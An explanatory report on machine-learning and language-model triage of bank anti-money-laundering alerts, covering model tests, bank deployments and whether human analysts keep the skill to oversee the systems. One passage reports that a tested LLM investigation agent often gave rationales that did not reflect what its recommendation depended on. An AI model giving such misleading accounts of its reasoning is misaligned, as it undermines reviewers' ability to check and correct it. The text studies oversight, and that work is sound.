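# AI triage of compliance alerts and the skill to oversee it

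## How compliance alerts are reviewed and where AI enters

Laws against money laundering require banks and payment firms to monitor their customers' activity and report anything that looks like crime to the authorities. Firms cannot read every payment, so they rely on transaction monitoring, the automated checking of customers' payments for signs of financial crime. When a payment or pattern of payments meets some criterion, the system issues an alert, a notice that a customer, payment or name needs review. A compliance analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. If the firm cannot rule out financial crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, counted 2,751,694 of them from 12,148 institutions in 2019 (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal;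 Comment Request*, 2020).

Most compliance alerts are false alarms. Firms therefore use machine-learning models to rank or close alerts, and since 2025 some have begun using language-model agents for parts of the investigation. The analysts whose work the software takes over are also expected to catch its mistakes, a skill they learned largely by reviewing alerts.

### From a rule to a report

American banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid these reports is called structuring, and it is illegal. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the part of the US bank examiners' manual that deals with suspicious activity, describes typical filters for detecting it. One flags cash transactions between, say, $7,000 and $10,000. Another flags deposits of around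 $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The manual also gives an example of a bad filter, which flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day and so misses structured deposits.

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $9,200, $9,500, $8,900 and $9,400 over two weeks. The filter detects the pattern and puts an alert in an analyst's queue, listing the rule, the dates and the amounts.

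The analyst now does the first-level review, which either closes the alert or escalates it. She opens the customer's due diligence file, which records what the business does and what activity the bank expects of it. She compares the deposits with the account's history and perhaps searches the news for the owner's name. The restaurant may simply take in about $9,000 in cash between trips to the bank. Deposits at two branches on one day, or money that leaves for an unrelated account the next morning, would be more suspicious. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the federal banking regulators, states that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR; the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rule. The analyst therefore has to infer the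 customer's intent from records that show amounts and dates.

If she finds the explanation good enough, she closes the alert. In the standard process that PwC (2019) sketches, the bank then treats the alert as a false positive, meaning that the activity had an innocent explanation, and does no further work on it. What she must write down depends on where she works. FFIEC's manual tells banks to document the specific reason for not filing. But it also directs examiners to the 2025 answers, in which FinCEN and the regulators say that no such requirement exists and that a short statement will usually do for a bank that chooses to keep a record. CBUAE's *Procedures for the Reporting of Suspicious Transactions*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, asks firms to describe in detail how they disposed of each alert. The difference matters beyond audit because triage models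 are later trained on closed alerts, and a note that says only "no concerns" leaves little to check.

If the explanation does not satisfy her, she escalates the alert. It becomes a case, sometimes together with linked alerts, and goes to an investigator who has more time and better tools. The investigator can examine a longer account history, connected accounts, subscription databases and any fraud department records on the customer. She then writes up the findings and recommends whether to file a SAR. She does not have to prove a crime or even identify one with certainty, since that is the job of law enforcement.

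The file then goes to a final decision maker, either one officer or a committee. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process, not on whether they would have decided each case the same way. The bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, counted from when it determines that the activity is suspicious, not from the alert. The report needs a narrative that explains what happened and why it looked wrong. FinCEN found that 44% of the narratives in 2019 were at most half a page long, and another 39% were at most a page.

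It is hard to say how long this process takes. Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* lists six stages in FinCEN's account of it, from maintaining the monitoring system to filing, and FinCEN estimated the burden of only the last three. For the review of cases, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) explains, FinCEN borrowed a figure from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade body for large banks, that 42% of cases end in a SAR. From that figure and the number of original reports, it inferred that there were 5.56 million cases, which it estimated took about 1.8 million hours to review, or some 20 minutes each. The banks' own survey, which Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report* summarises, found that each SAR took 21.41 hours of work, compared with FinCEN's estimate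 of 1.98. Part of that gap arises because FinCEN left out running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, saying it lacked the information to estimate their burden. Triage models are used mostly in those early stages, so the official estimates omit the labour that the software is meant to save.

### Why most alerts are false

A monitoring rule usually looks at one kind of behaviour and applies a fixed threshold. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a 2026 white paper, gives this as the main reason rules produce so many false positives, since many honest customers handle cash and a cash threshold flags them too. An inheritance or a house sale can trigger a rule in the same way.

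Because money laundering is rare, even a rule that seldom flags honest customers can produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a bank has a million customers, 1,000 of whom launder money, and its rule flags 80% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. The rule produces 800 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so about 96% of its alerts are false.

The term "false positive rate" has two meanings. When people in the industry cite a false positive rate of 95%, they mean that 95% of alerts are false. Statisticians mean the share of innocent customers who get flagged, which is 2% in the example. Precision and recall are less ambiguous measures. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that prove suspicious, about 4% in the example. Recall is the share of all suspicious activity that the system catches, 80% in the example. For a model or reviewer working through a queue, recall is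 the share of all suspicious alerts caught. Loosening the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision.

The most widely cited figure is that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on the website of the software vendor DataVisor, attributes it to a report by the consulting firm PwC. Retail Banker International, a trade magazine, calls 95% an estimate that "keeps popping up". The range appears to come from PwC's report rather than a public dataset, so it is best read as an industry estimate. The rate can be higher at individual banks. A PwC director told Emerj, a publisher of AI market research, about a client with 10,000 alerts a month, over 99% of them false, each taking at least 20 to 30 minutes. If his figures are right, that bank spent at least 3,300 to 5,000 hours a month to find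 fewer than 100 alerts that weren't false.

Better evidence comes from *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021), which used about a year of data from a real bank, with roughly half a million alerted transfers. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious. The paper also cites a published range of 95 to 98% for the share of alerts that are false. One anonymous bank cannot establish an industry average, but its data make the usual estimate believable.

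All these numbers share a weakness because they depend on banks' own decisions. "False" means that an analyst closed the alert, and "suspicious" generally means that the bank filed a report. If the restaurant owner was laundering money and the analyst believed his story, the alert still counts as a false positive. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that there is "no gold standard for labels" in transaction monitoring, whether a bank uses escalations, SARs or account closures as its labels.

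### Four places where AI enters

*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), published by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, divides banks' uses of AI in transaction monitoring into risk detection, alert triaging and investigation. For oversight, triaging should be split in two according to whether a person still looks at low-scoring alerts, because this makes a great difference.

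In detection, a model replaces the rule or works beside it. It scores every customer within its scope and issues an alert for those above a threshold. Some models learn from past cases. Others look for customers who behave differently from similar customers, which can reveal new schemes but also produces more false positives. Customers missed by a model or a rule never become alerts, but anyone can read a rule and work out whom it will miss.

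After the rules produce alerts, a triage model scores each one by how likely it is to prove suspicious. The model is trained on thousands of earlier alerts and what analysts decided about them. The restaurant's alert might get a low score because the account has shown the same pattern for six years, or a high one because the account has started sending money to accounts with a bad history.

Prioritisation uses the score to order the queue, and staff still review every alert. If the model ranks a dangerous alert too low, it waits behind harmless ones. The mistake causes only a delay as long as the bank has enough staff to reach the bottom of the queue.

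With suppression, the bank closes or shelves alerts below a certain score without human review, so routine work doesn't reveal mistakes. The bank can look for them through below-threshold sampling, in which people review a random sample of the alerts or activity that the system passed over. The Dutch Banking Association recommends this but acknowledges that samples tend to be small, with a large margin of error, because analysts' time is scarce, and that reviewers often check sampled items more quickly than they would real alerts. Suppression also reduces the number of new human decisions about low-scoring alerts, which the bank needs to retrain or test the model.

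Investigation agents, language-model systems that gather evidence on an alert and recommend or make a decision, take on the most of the analyst's own work. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes one that was tested on synthetic data. For each alert, the system collects the triggering rule, the relevant transactions, the customer's file, the bank's policies and similar past cases. It then proposes to dismiss, monitor or escalate, and supplies a written rationale with citations, a statement of confidence and suggested next steps. The analyst reviewing the restaurant's alert could still check the rationale against the sources, but she would be starting from the system's conclusion. This raises concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. HKMA names over-reliance among the risks that banks must show they can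 manage. Banks can monitor the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject, although a low rate can mean either that the system is good or that reviewers are inattentive.

For now the last step has mostly stayed with people. Dutch banks, according to their association, still have analysts make the decision to file.

Other kinds of alert follow a similar route, but reviewers have different questions to answer. Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and of parties to a payment with official lists, and the analyst mostly has to decide whether, say, this Ali Hassan is the one on the list or someone else with the same name. The payment may be held until the analyst decides. Fraud review is faster still, since the money may be gone within minutes, and some banks freeze payments in near real time. Transaction monitoring usually happens after the payment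 has gone through, so analysts have more time. Trade surveillance looks for insider dealing and market manipulation in orders, trades and messages, so the reviewer needs to know how markets work.

### What "oversight" asks of people

When a bank says humans oversee its triage system, it may mean any of three abilities, and it can have one without the others.

An analyst can judge a case unaided if she can review the restaurant's file without seeing a score or draft and reach a decision she could defend. This is the ordinary skill of alert review. The FFIEC expects banks to staff the work with sufficiently experienced people and to keep training them.

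Knowing how a triage model fails is different from knowing how to investigate alerts. The former includes knowing that the model only scores activity that triggered a rule, that its accuracy drifts as customers and criminals change their habits, and which types of customer tend to get scores that are too low. An excellent investigator may know none of this, because her queue includes the model's false alarms but not the cases it missed. The data scientist who validated the model may know all of it but be unable to distinguish structuring from a busy restaurant's ordinary cash deposits.

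Analysts also need the authority and time to overrule the system. An analyst who suspects that the model is wrong needs the right to reopen the alert, a workload that leaves her more than a few minutes to investigate, and someone who will change the threshold if she is right. The Dutch Banking Association says that people in oversight roles need "the mandate, competence, and training to intervene", along with controls that the system cannot override. FFIEC addresses time indirectly by telling examiners that banks should not set the volume of alerts solely to fit the staff they have.

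Oversight skill is the ability to judge an alert unaided, notice when the system is wrong, and get it corrected. The question is whether teams that depend on AI triage keep this skill. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, threatens the first of these abilities most directly, because suppression and investigation agents both take away practice. But analysts hired after the software was introduced may never have had the ability, and a team of veterans can fail just as badly if nobody shows them the alerts that the model closed. No study found so far directly measures skill loss in a compliance team. The evidence has to come from tests of the models, banks' own reports, experiments, other occupations and enforcement records, and most of it bears on only one of the three abilities.

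## Triage models tested on past bank data

Researchers usually test a triage model on alerts that analysts have already decided. They train the model on older alerts, run it on newer ones and compare its scores with the analysts' decisions. In the best-known tests on real bank data, a model could remove much of the queue while losing only a small share of the suspicious alerts. But these tests treat the analysts' decisions as correct, so they measure how closely the model agrees with the analysts, and nobody knows exactly how often the analysts were right.

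### Building a triage model

Most triage models are supervised, meaning they learn from examples with known answers. The developer first turns each old alert into features, the numbers the model takes as input. For the restaurant owner with four cash deposits of about $9,000, these might include the cash he deposited this week, his largest deposit in two months and the ratio of this week's deposits to his usual week's. Eddin and colleagues generated about 400 such features from the money each account sent and received, using five time windows from one day to two months, and kept the 100 or so that helped most. Comparing short windows with long ones lets the model distinguish a restaurant that has always been busy from one that became busy recently.

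Other features describe linked accounts. Eddin and colleagues treated accounts as points in a network and transfers as arrows between them. They counted how many accounts paid the customer or received money from him, then made the same counts for each of those accounts. They also used a method called GuiltyWalker, which starts at the customer's account and follows transfers at random until it reaches an account already known to be suspicious or has no more transfers to follow. It repeats this walk 50 times, and the share of walks that end at a suspicious account becomes a feature. If the restaurant pays a supplier whom the bank recently reported, this feature can rise even if the restaurant's cash deposits have not changed.

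Each old alert also needs a label, the answer the model should predict. The label is usually 1 if the bank filed a SAR and 0 if it didn't.

Training then produces a formula that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. The final models in the studies on real data discussed here were all gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features (did cash deposits double this month?) that ends in a number. The software adds small trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. The usual measure of error is logistic loss. If an alert's score is p, its loss is −ln(p) when the bank reported it and −ln(1 − p) when the bank did not. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the total loss. A reported alert adds about 0.1 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1.

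The developer holds back the newest alerts for the test, since a model trained on them would look better than it was. Eddin and colleagues trained on the oldest 60% of their data, chose between models on the next 10% and tested on the last 30%. The Dutch Banking Association says all of one customer's records should go into the same portion, because otherwise the model can score well by memorising particular customers' habits.

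The last step is to choose a threshold, which training doesn't determine. If the bank uses suppression, it will shelve alerts that score below this threshold. The bank can choose the threshold to remove a given share of false positives, to reach a target for recall (the Dutch Banking Association mentions 95% as an example) or to match the number of alerts its staff can review. If the bank justifies suppression by saying that alerts below the threshold have, say, less than a 1% chance of leading to a SAR, it also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about one in a hundred alerts that score 0.01 should lead to a SAR.

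### The first large tests

Most of the Eddin study's researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, but the alerts came from a real bank. They trained 50 models and picked the one that did best when the threshold let through 20% of the false positives. On the test data, this model kept close to 80% of the suspicious accounts. Adding the counts of linked accounts raised that by 11.6 percentage points, so the paper's main result is 80% fewer false positives with over 90% of the true positives kept.

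Combining GuiltyWalker with the counts raised the gain to 15.5 points. This result assumes that the bank knew the outcome of every earlier alert by the next day, but real investigations take longer. With a seven-day delay, the gain from GuiltyWalker alone fell from 13.4 points to 6.4, and it added nothing to a model that already had the counts. The 90% figure therefore holds under a realistic delay, but the higher one, around 95%, probably does not.

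To illustrate the main result, suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are truly suspicious and 9,500 are false positives. The model cuts 80% of the false positives, leaving 1,900, and keeps 90% of the suspicious alerts, or 450. Analysts now have 2,350 alerts to review, of which 19% are suspicious, up from 5%. The bank shelves the other 7,650, of which 50 (0.65%) are suspicious.

At 20 minutes an alert, the bank saves 2,550 hours of work. It also misses a tenth of the suspicious activity that its rules had already found. It is unlikely to notice this by accident, because a person would have to open about 150 shelved alerts to find one that mattered. If the bank used the same scores only to order the queue, the 50 it now misses would still reach an analyst, but the bank would save far less time.

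The 19% depends on the share of alerts that are suspicious as well as on the model. If only 300 of the 10,000 alerts were suspicious, which is closer to the share in Eddin's data, the same model would leave 2,210 alerts, of which 12% would be suspicious. Precision figures from two banks are therefore hard to compare.

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020), the older of the two well-known tests, used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Its model scored single transactions, including ordinary payments that had never raised an alert, so it was partly a detection model. It trained on 13,782 of the 28,167 transactions available from April 2014 to June 2016. The test used 4,967 transactions from the following six months, of which DNB had reported 147. The model used about 1,100 features, including how often earlier alerts about the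 same person or company had ended in a report.

DNB's staff had checked all 2,557 alerts in the test set. If they had worked down the model's ranking instead, they would have found 95% of the reported transactions after about 1,565 checks, which is 39% less work. The paper's figure is 36% because it compares the model with a bank that also misses 5% of its reports, by skipping alerts at random. This seems the fairer comparison. If finding 80% of the reported transactions were enough, the saving would be 51%, but the bank would miss about 29 of the 147 reports instead of about seven.

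These savings were measured on a mixture of alerts and ordinary payments, which are easier to rule out. The paper also gives the model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reported transaction scores higher than a randomly chosen unreported one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.907 on the whole test set but 0.822 on alerts alone. A triage model works only on alerts, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

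Jullum and colleagues also trained a version without the alerts that DNB had investigated and not reported. Its AUC on alerts fell to 0.706. Those alerts look much more like reported transactions than ordinary payments do, and without them the model gave innocent alerts high scores. Many developers left such alerts out at the time, and Jullum and colleagues suggest this may be because banks had not kept them. These alerts are essential training data for triage models, and analysts add to them each time they close an alert without reporting it.

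### Tests from 2026

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe gradient boosting as still the dominant approach in deployed anti-money-laundering systems. The team works at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and used gradient boosting to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Their model replaces rules instead of ranking the alerts that rules produce, but they train and test it the same way as a model that ranks alerts. Its labels are somewhat better than usual because some come from police orders to seize funds. The rest come from the bank's investigators.

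The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. In a test on four weeks of data from December 2025, 91% of the cases above the threshold were mules, and the model caught 82% of the mules. OCBC reports similar precision in live use. But the test included only cases that someone had reviewed, so it left out any mules among the thousands of unreviewed cases. Recall across all the bank's customers may therefore be much lower than 82%.

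Real examples of laundering can be very scarce. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) used 148 insurance claims that the Norwegian insurer Fremtind had both refused to pay and reported for suspected laundering, along with about 2.5 million legitimate claims. Results were much better when the training data also included about 3,400 claims that Fremtind had investigated for ordinary fraud. The best model placed nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases in the top 2 to 6% of claims, the range that Fremtind considers a realistic workload for its investigators. A bank with few SARs might be able to use its fraud team's labels in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

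Many researchers have no access to real data, so they use synthetic transactions. A program plants the laundering, so they know which payments are laundering and which are not. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) tested a model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. About 0.1% of transactions in the full dataset are laundering, so the test period probably held around 1,400 laundering transactions, of which the model caught fewer than 5%. With real data, the researchers would not have known about much of the laundering the model missed.

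The disadvantage of simulated data is that the launderers behave as the programmer imagined. Nahimana and Gaba say that such results should count as evidence for a method, not as a forecast of its performance in production. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), another test on simulated payments, acknowledges that the same person wrote its simulator and its detector, and that the planted schemes may be easier to separate from honest payments than real ones would be.

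The language-model system by Torres and colleagues was also tested on synthetic data. Its main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, which the dataset's makers generated from a statistical model of confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. A second dataset comes from a simulator with known laundering patterns. The researchers also had to write the policy documents that the system consults, and for the main dataset they automatically generated the notes on past cases, which are tidier than real case notes.

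The design checks the language model's draft in two ways. First, a program confirms that all the cited evidence exists and that amounts and dates match the records. If anything fails, the language model has to try again. The system then runs counterfactual checks, which change the facts to see how the answer changes. If the draft recommends escalating the restaurant's alert because of structuring, the system can remove the structuring pattern and see whether the recommendation changes. It can also delete a cited document and see whether the new draft still relies on it.

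Torres and colleagues compared the full system with simpler ones on alerts that deserved escalation:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Model of the transaction network | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Language model with evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 |

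The language model alone did worse than ordinary decision trees. Most of the improvement came from giving it evidence, and some of that may reflect having more information, since the version without retrieval got only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. The paper describes its language models only as a large general-purpose one and a smaller, cheaper one, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do unaided. Even the full system failed to escalate a quarter of the alerts it should have.

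The explanations improved more than the decisions did. With the language model alone, only 62% of citations pointed to evidence that existed, compared with 98% for the full system. Because an existing citation can still be irrelevant, the researchers also measured whether the cited evidence contained the names and figures in the sentence, and the full system scored 88%. When they removed an important piece of evidence, the system adjusted its answer properly about 76% of the time. In the other cases, an analyst would have read a rationale that did not reflect what the recommendation depended on, and checking the citations would not have revealed this. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that no expert investigators reviewed the rationales.

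OCBC uses its language model for a smaller task, explaining in words why the tree model gave a customer a high score. Evaluators rated the best of three language models 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 20 real alerts. Common errors across the three included exaggerating a feature's contribution to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten.

### What past decisions leave out

A bank rarely learns whether a customer it reported was guilty. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge this and say they model suspicious behaviour rather than actual laundering. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper about simulating bank data, says that even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank seldom hears promptly, if at all. So a model that kept 90% of true positives in a study kept 90% of the alerts that the bank had reported.

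The difference could be large. Suppose that analysts had wrongly closed another 100 suspicious alerts in the queue of 10,000 because they believed a plausible story. If these resemble other closed alerts, the model will shelve about 80 of them, and the test will count all 80 as false positives correctly removed. The measured recall will be 90%, but the model will have kept only 470 of 600 suspicious alerts, or 78%. The figure of 100 is invented, and no bank knows its own. A model that predicts the analysts' decisions better could even miss more of these alerts, because it would copy their errors more exactly.

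Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, marking harmless activity as suspicious. Goldar and colleagues cite a British review that found that firms without clear feedback tend to file reports mainly to show that they are complying. A model trained on such reports will rank similar harmless alerts highly. The number of cases an insurer investigates can also change with staffing, priorities or pressure from regulators. A model may then learn to recognise periods when many cases were investigated instead of signs of laundering. Goldar and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the dates of legitimate and investigated claims.

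Some customers are also mislabelled because of whom they deal with. Eddin and colleagues marked every account in a reported transfer as suspicious for that day, so they may have marked innocent people's accounts too. *AMLgentex* calls this guilt by association and simulates it as a source of error. Mistakes can also enter a model's inputs. Jullum's model used the outcomes of earlier alerts about a customer as input, so one wrong decision could affect both what the model learned and how it scored that customer later.

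Suppression is also a problem because shelved alerts yield no new labels. According to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the research, a model trained only on previously flagged clients can raise new alarms if the bank had some chance of flagging every kind of client who might be suspicious. Formally, P(s = 1 | x) > 0 wherever P(y = 1 | x) > 0, where x is a client's features, s = 1 means that the bank flagged the client, and y = 1 means that the client is suspicious.

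Suppression breaks the equivalent condition for human review, because an alert below the threshold can't reach an analyst unless the bank samples it. When the bank retrains the model, it can treat the 7,650 shelved alerts as innocent, which teaches the model that the 50 suspicious ones among them were innocent too. Or it can leave them all out and lose many of the closed alerts that Jullum's model needed. Removing every closed alert gave that model an AUC of 0.706. Suppression removes only some, so the loss should be smaller, but none of these studies measured it.

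Fraud detection can have the reverse problem. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems in which nobody verifies the cases that the model classifies as fraud, so false alarms stay in the data as fraud and later models learn from them. In both settings, the model's decisions determine which of its mistakes people can discover.

Past data cannot show how criminals will respond to the model either, since they had no reason to adapt to it before the bank used it. Splitting the data by date helps with changes already under way, but the test periods are short (six months for DNB and roughly three or four for Eddin's bank). New schemes may also be slow to appear in the labels. In the *KONTOGRAPH* simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and evasive versions of a scheme receive one about half as often as standard versions. These rates are the simulator's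 assumptions, but they show how a model can look stable while it misses the newest methods.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model. The Dutch Banking Association suggests retraining periodically, for example once a year, even if performance has not visibly declined. Retraining requires new decisions from analysts, who by then have been working with the model's scores in view. If they have started to agree with high scores out of habit, they will confirm more of the model's alerts. Measured precision will rise, and the next version will be trained on their agreement as though it were independent evidence.

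The analysts' original judgements may not have been very good. Goldar and colleagues cite work by Ogbeide and colleagues (2023) in which experienced anti-money-laundering professionals matched court outcomes no better than novices did. If that holds widely, a triage model is trained on weaker judgements than its test results imply, and losing some of the analysts' skill might matter less than feared. But the bank has few other ways to correct errors. The Dutch Banking Association relies on experienced analysts to recheck samples of decisions and keep the labels reliable, so the bank needs people who can still judge an alert without the model.

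## What banks report after putting AI triage into use

Banks that use AI to monitor payments report fewer false alerts and faster investigations. Some of these figures come from daily operation, so they reflect current customers and criminals, which tests on past data cannot do. But nearly all the figures come from the banks or from firms that sell them software and advice, and they mostly measure workload. In a Chartis Research survey, over 20% of banks had AI fully operational in anti-money-laundering transaction monitoring. HSBC gives one of the clearer accounts of how it got its numbers.

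### HSBC's Dynamic Risk Assessment

HSBC built its system, Dynamic Risk Assessment, with Google and piloted it in 2021. The model learns from records of customers, payments and past suspicious activity, and its risk scores feed into the software analysts use to manage cases. It replaced the bank's rules, so it is a detection model rather than a triage model.

The main figures come from *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* (May, 2023), an article on Google Cloud's website by one of the bank's heads of financial crime. He writes that the bank's AI system finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the rules did, with 60% fewer alerts. The amount roughly doubled in commercial banking and almost quadrupled in retail banking. HSBC compared the 12 months after the system went live with the 12 months before and adjusted for seasonal changes. It also left out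 the first month after launch, when a backlog of detections could have inflated the result.

HSBC's own web page, *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, describes the 60% differently, as a fall in "false positive cases". The difference affects how many alerts analysts have to review. Suppose the rules produced 10,000 alerts, of which 500 were suspicious, and the new system finds four times as many suspicious ones, or 2,000. If the total number of alerts fell by 60%, analysts now get 4,000, and half of them are suspicious. If only the false positives fell by 60%, analysts get 5,800, of which 34% are suspicious. Both would be a large improvement on the original 5%, but the second would require 45% more reviews.

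A comparison of one year with the next also includes the effects of everything else that changed. May mentions results in the UK and Hong Kong, and the HKMA reports that transactions on Hong Kong's fast payment system more than tripled in four years, about 35% a year. Growth like that could increase suspicious activity under any system, though it would hardly explain a doubling within a year. The bank's investigators also decided what counted as suspicious, so if they trusted the new system more than the old rules, they may have reported borderline activity they would once have dismissed.

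In June 2026, the HKMA published case studies of four banks without naming them in the text. "Bank A" is almost certainly HSBC, since its system has the same name and headline results as HSBC's. The case study also reports that investigations became about 50% faster, without giving a baseline, and that the bank filed over 137,000 suspicious activity reports worldwide in 2025. The HKMA wrote the document to encourage banks to adopt AI and doesn't describe checking the figures itself.

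### Three other banks in Hong Kong

Bank B is probably OCBC, whose initials appear in one of the case study's diagrams. It kept its rules and added two layers of machine learning. The first prioritises the alerts the rules produce. The second gives each customer a risk score between 0 and 1 that changes with the customer's behaviour and takes account of links to other customers. The bank says its main aim was to catch more criminals, whereas other banks use AI mostly to save work. But the case study gives no figures for criminals caught or work saved, so it is useful mainly as a description of the design. It also mentions "significant re-training" so that staff could work as analysts and investigators instead of simply enforcing rules.

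Bank C, a digital bank, screens applicants when they open accounts, before any alert exists. Customers apply remotely and submit pictures of themselves, and the bank's software looks for faces and backgrounds that recur across supposedly unrelated applicants. In one instance it linked more than 200 accounts through details such as similar furniture or the same kind of moving vehicle. The bank reports that it detects 30% more mule accounts and that its transaction monitoring produces 25% fewer alerts. It attributes the drop in alerts largely to keeping criminals from opening accounts.

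HSBC says it removed false alarms, so a higher share of the alerts its analysts review should involve real crime. Bank C instead removed customers who would have caused genuine alerts, so that share may fall. Both banks can report fewer alerts, but their analysts get quite different practice from the alerts that remain.

Bank D used a model to look for shell companies and mule accounts among its commercial customers. The model gave 42% of customers a high-risk rating where the rules had given them a medium-risk one, though the HKMA doesn't say which customers that percentage is based on. The bank escalated 70% of this group for investigation and closed the accounts of "40% of these customers". That could mean 40% of the whole group or 40% of those investigated, which would be 28% of the group.

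Even with this ambiguity, Bank D's figures are more informative about detection than a fall in alerts, because they compare how two systems rated the same customers. They suggest that the rules had underrated many customers whom the bank later decided to drop. But nobody outside the bank knows how many customers the rules rated as high-risk and the model rated as safe, or what investigating those customers would have found.

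### A scoring model on top of existing rules

The closest match to triage as defined here comes from Halford, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a scoring model for managing money laundering transactions using machine learning*. They left the existing rules in place, trained a model to mimic how analysts reviewed alerts, and tried it in live operation. The model "hibernated" low-risk alerts, which is a form of suppression. It sent medium-risk alerts to the first-level team and high-risk alerts straight to the second-level investigators.

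Before the change, staff reviewed every alert. By the end of the trial, the model was hibernating 19% of alerts and escalating 18%. At those rates, out of 10,000 alerts, the first-level team would review 6,300, investigators would receive 1,800 directly, and 1,900 would go unread. The time taken to investigate and submit SARs fell by 61%. Part of that reduction may come from skipping the first-level queue, so investigators didn't necessarily spend 61% fewer hours on each report.

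The model shelved far fewer alerts than seemed possible from the tests on past data. Eddin and colleagues' model could remove 80% of false positives, but it would also remove about a tenth of the suspicious alerts. A bank that shelves only the safest 19% of alerts should miss far fewer suspicious ones, if the scores are good. Halford and colleagues say that their model consistently identified low-risk alerts correctly. Since they trained it to copy analysts' reviews, "correctly" presumably means that an analyst would have closed the alert too.

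First-level analysts stopped seeing the alerts with obvious innocent explanations and the ones that looked most like crime. The remaining alerts are probably harder on average, which might sharpen an experienced analyst's judgement, but a new analyst would have fewer clear examples of either kind to learn from.

### Agents that investigate alerts

Starling, a British digital bank, uses an AI agent that does more than score alerts. According to The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, the agent investigates an alert from the monitoring system, writes the audit trail and issues a decision, all within 17 seconds. Starling built the agent into its own core banking software, so the agent can read a customer's history directly instead of requesting it from separate systems.

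Starling has not disclosed how much of this work people review. Nor has it published the number of alerts, the share that are false or how long investigations took before, so nobody outside the bank can calculate the saving. If a person spends five minutes checking each decision, the agent's speed of 17 seconds per alert hardly matters. If nobody checks the alerts that the agent closes, the bank is suppressing alerts and attaching a written explanation. Human review matters more at Starling than at most banks because the FCA, the British regulator, fined it £29 million in 2024 for financial crime failings related to its sanctions screening.

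FIS, an American company that supplies software to banks, announced its agent with Anthropic in May 2026, when BMO and Amalgamated Bank were already involved in its development. In October, FIS (2026) put it on sale to any US bank and said that Amalgamated was deploying it. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, first works out what is normal for the customer from the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour. It then gathers the evidence, writes a summary in which every statement links to a source record, and recommends what to do. An analyst must explicitly confirm every case closure.

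The announcement says the agent should cut Amalgamated's time for first-level review by more than 90%, for second-level investigation by about 98% and for writing the SAR narrative by more than 80%. These are projections, not measurements, as another report in The Paypers (2026) points out. The bank based them on an analysis of its current workflows and the abilities it expected the agent to have. Genpact (2026), an outsourcing and technology company that sells a similar agent, likewise "expects" its agent to cut handling time by up to 80%. AMP, an Australian and New Zealand financial company, is among the first to use Genpact's agent.

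FIS's figures also conflict with its account of how analysts spend their time. The company says that analysts have plenty of judgement but lose time collecting evidence, and it cites an estimate that collecting takes 40 to 60% of an investigation. On that estimate, an agent that collected all the evidence instantly would cut the time by 60% at most. A 90% cut would require analysts to spend much less time thinking as well.

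If a first-level review takes 30 minutes, split evenly between collecting evidence and analysis, a 90% cut leaves three minutes for everything, including reading the agent's summary, checking the links and deciding whether to agree. Amalgamated's analysts may spend a larger share of their time collecting evidence than the industry estimate. But even if collecting took 80% of the review, their time for analysis would fall from six minutes to three. In second-level investigation, a 98% cut reduces five hours to six minutes. A person must still confirm each closure, but may not have time to disagree.

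### McKinsey's figures

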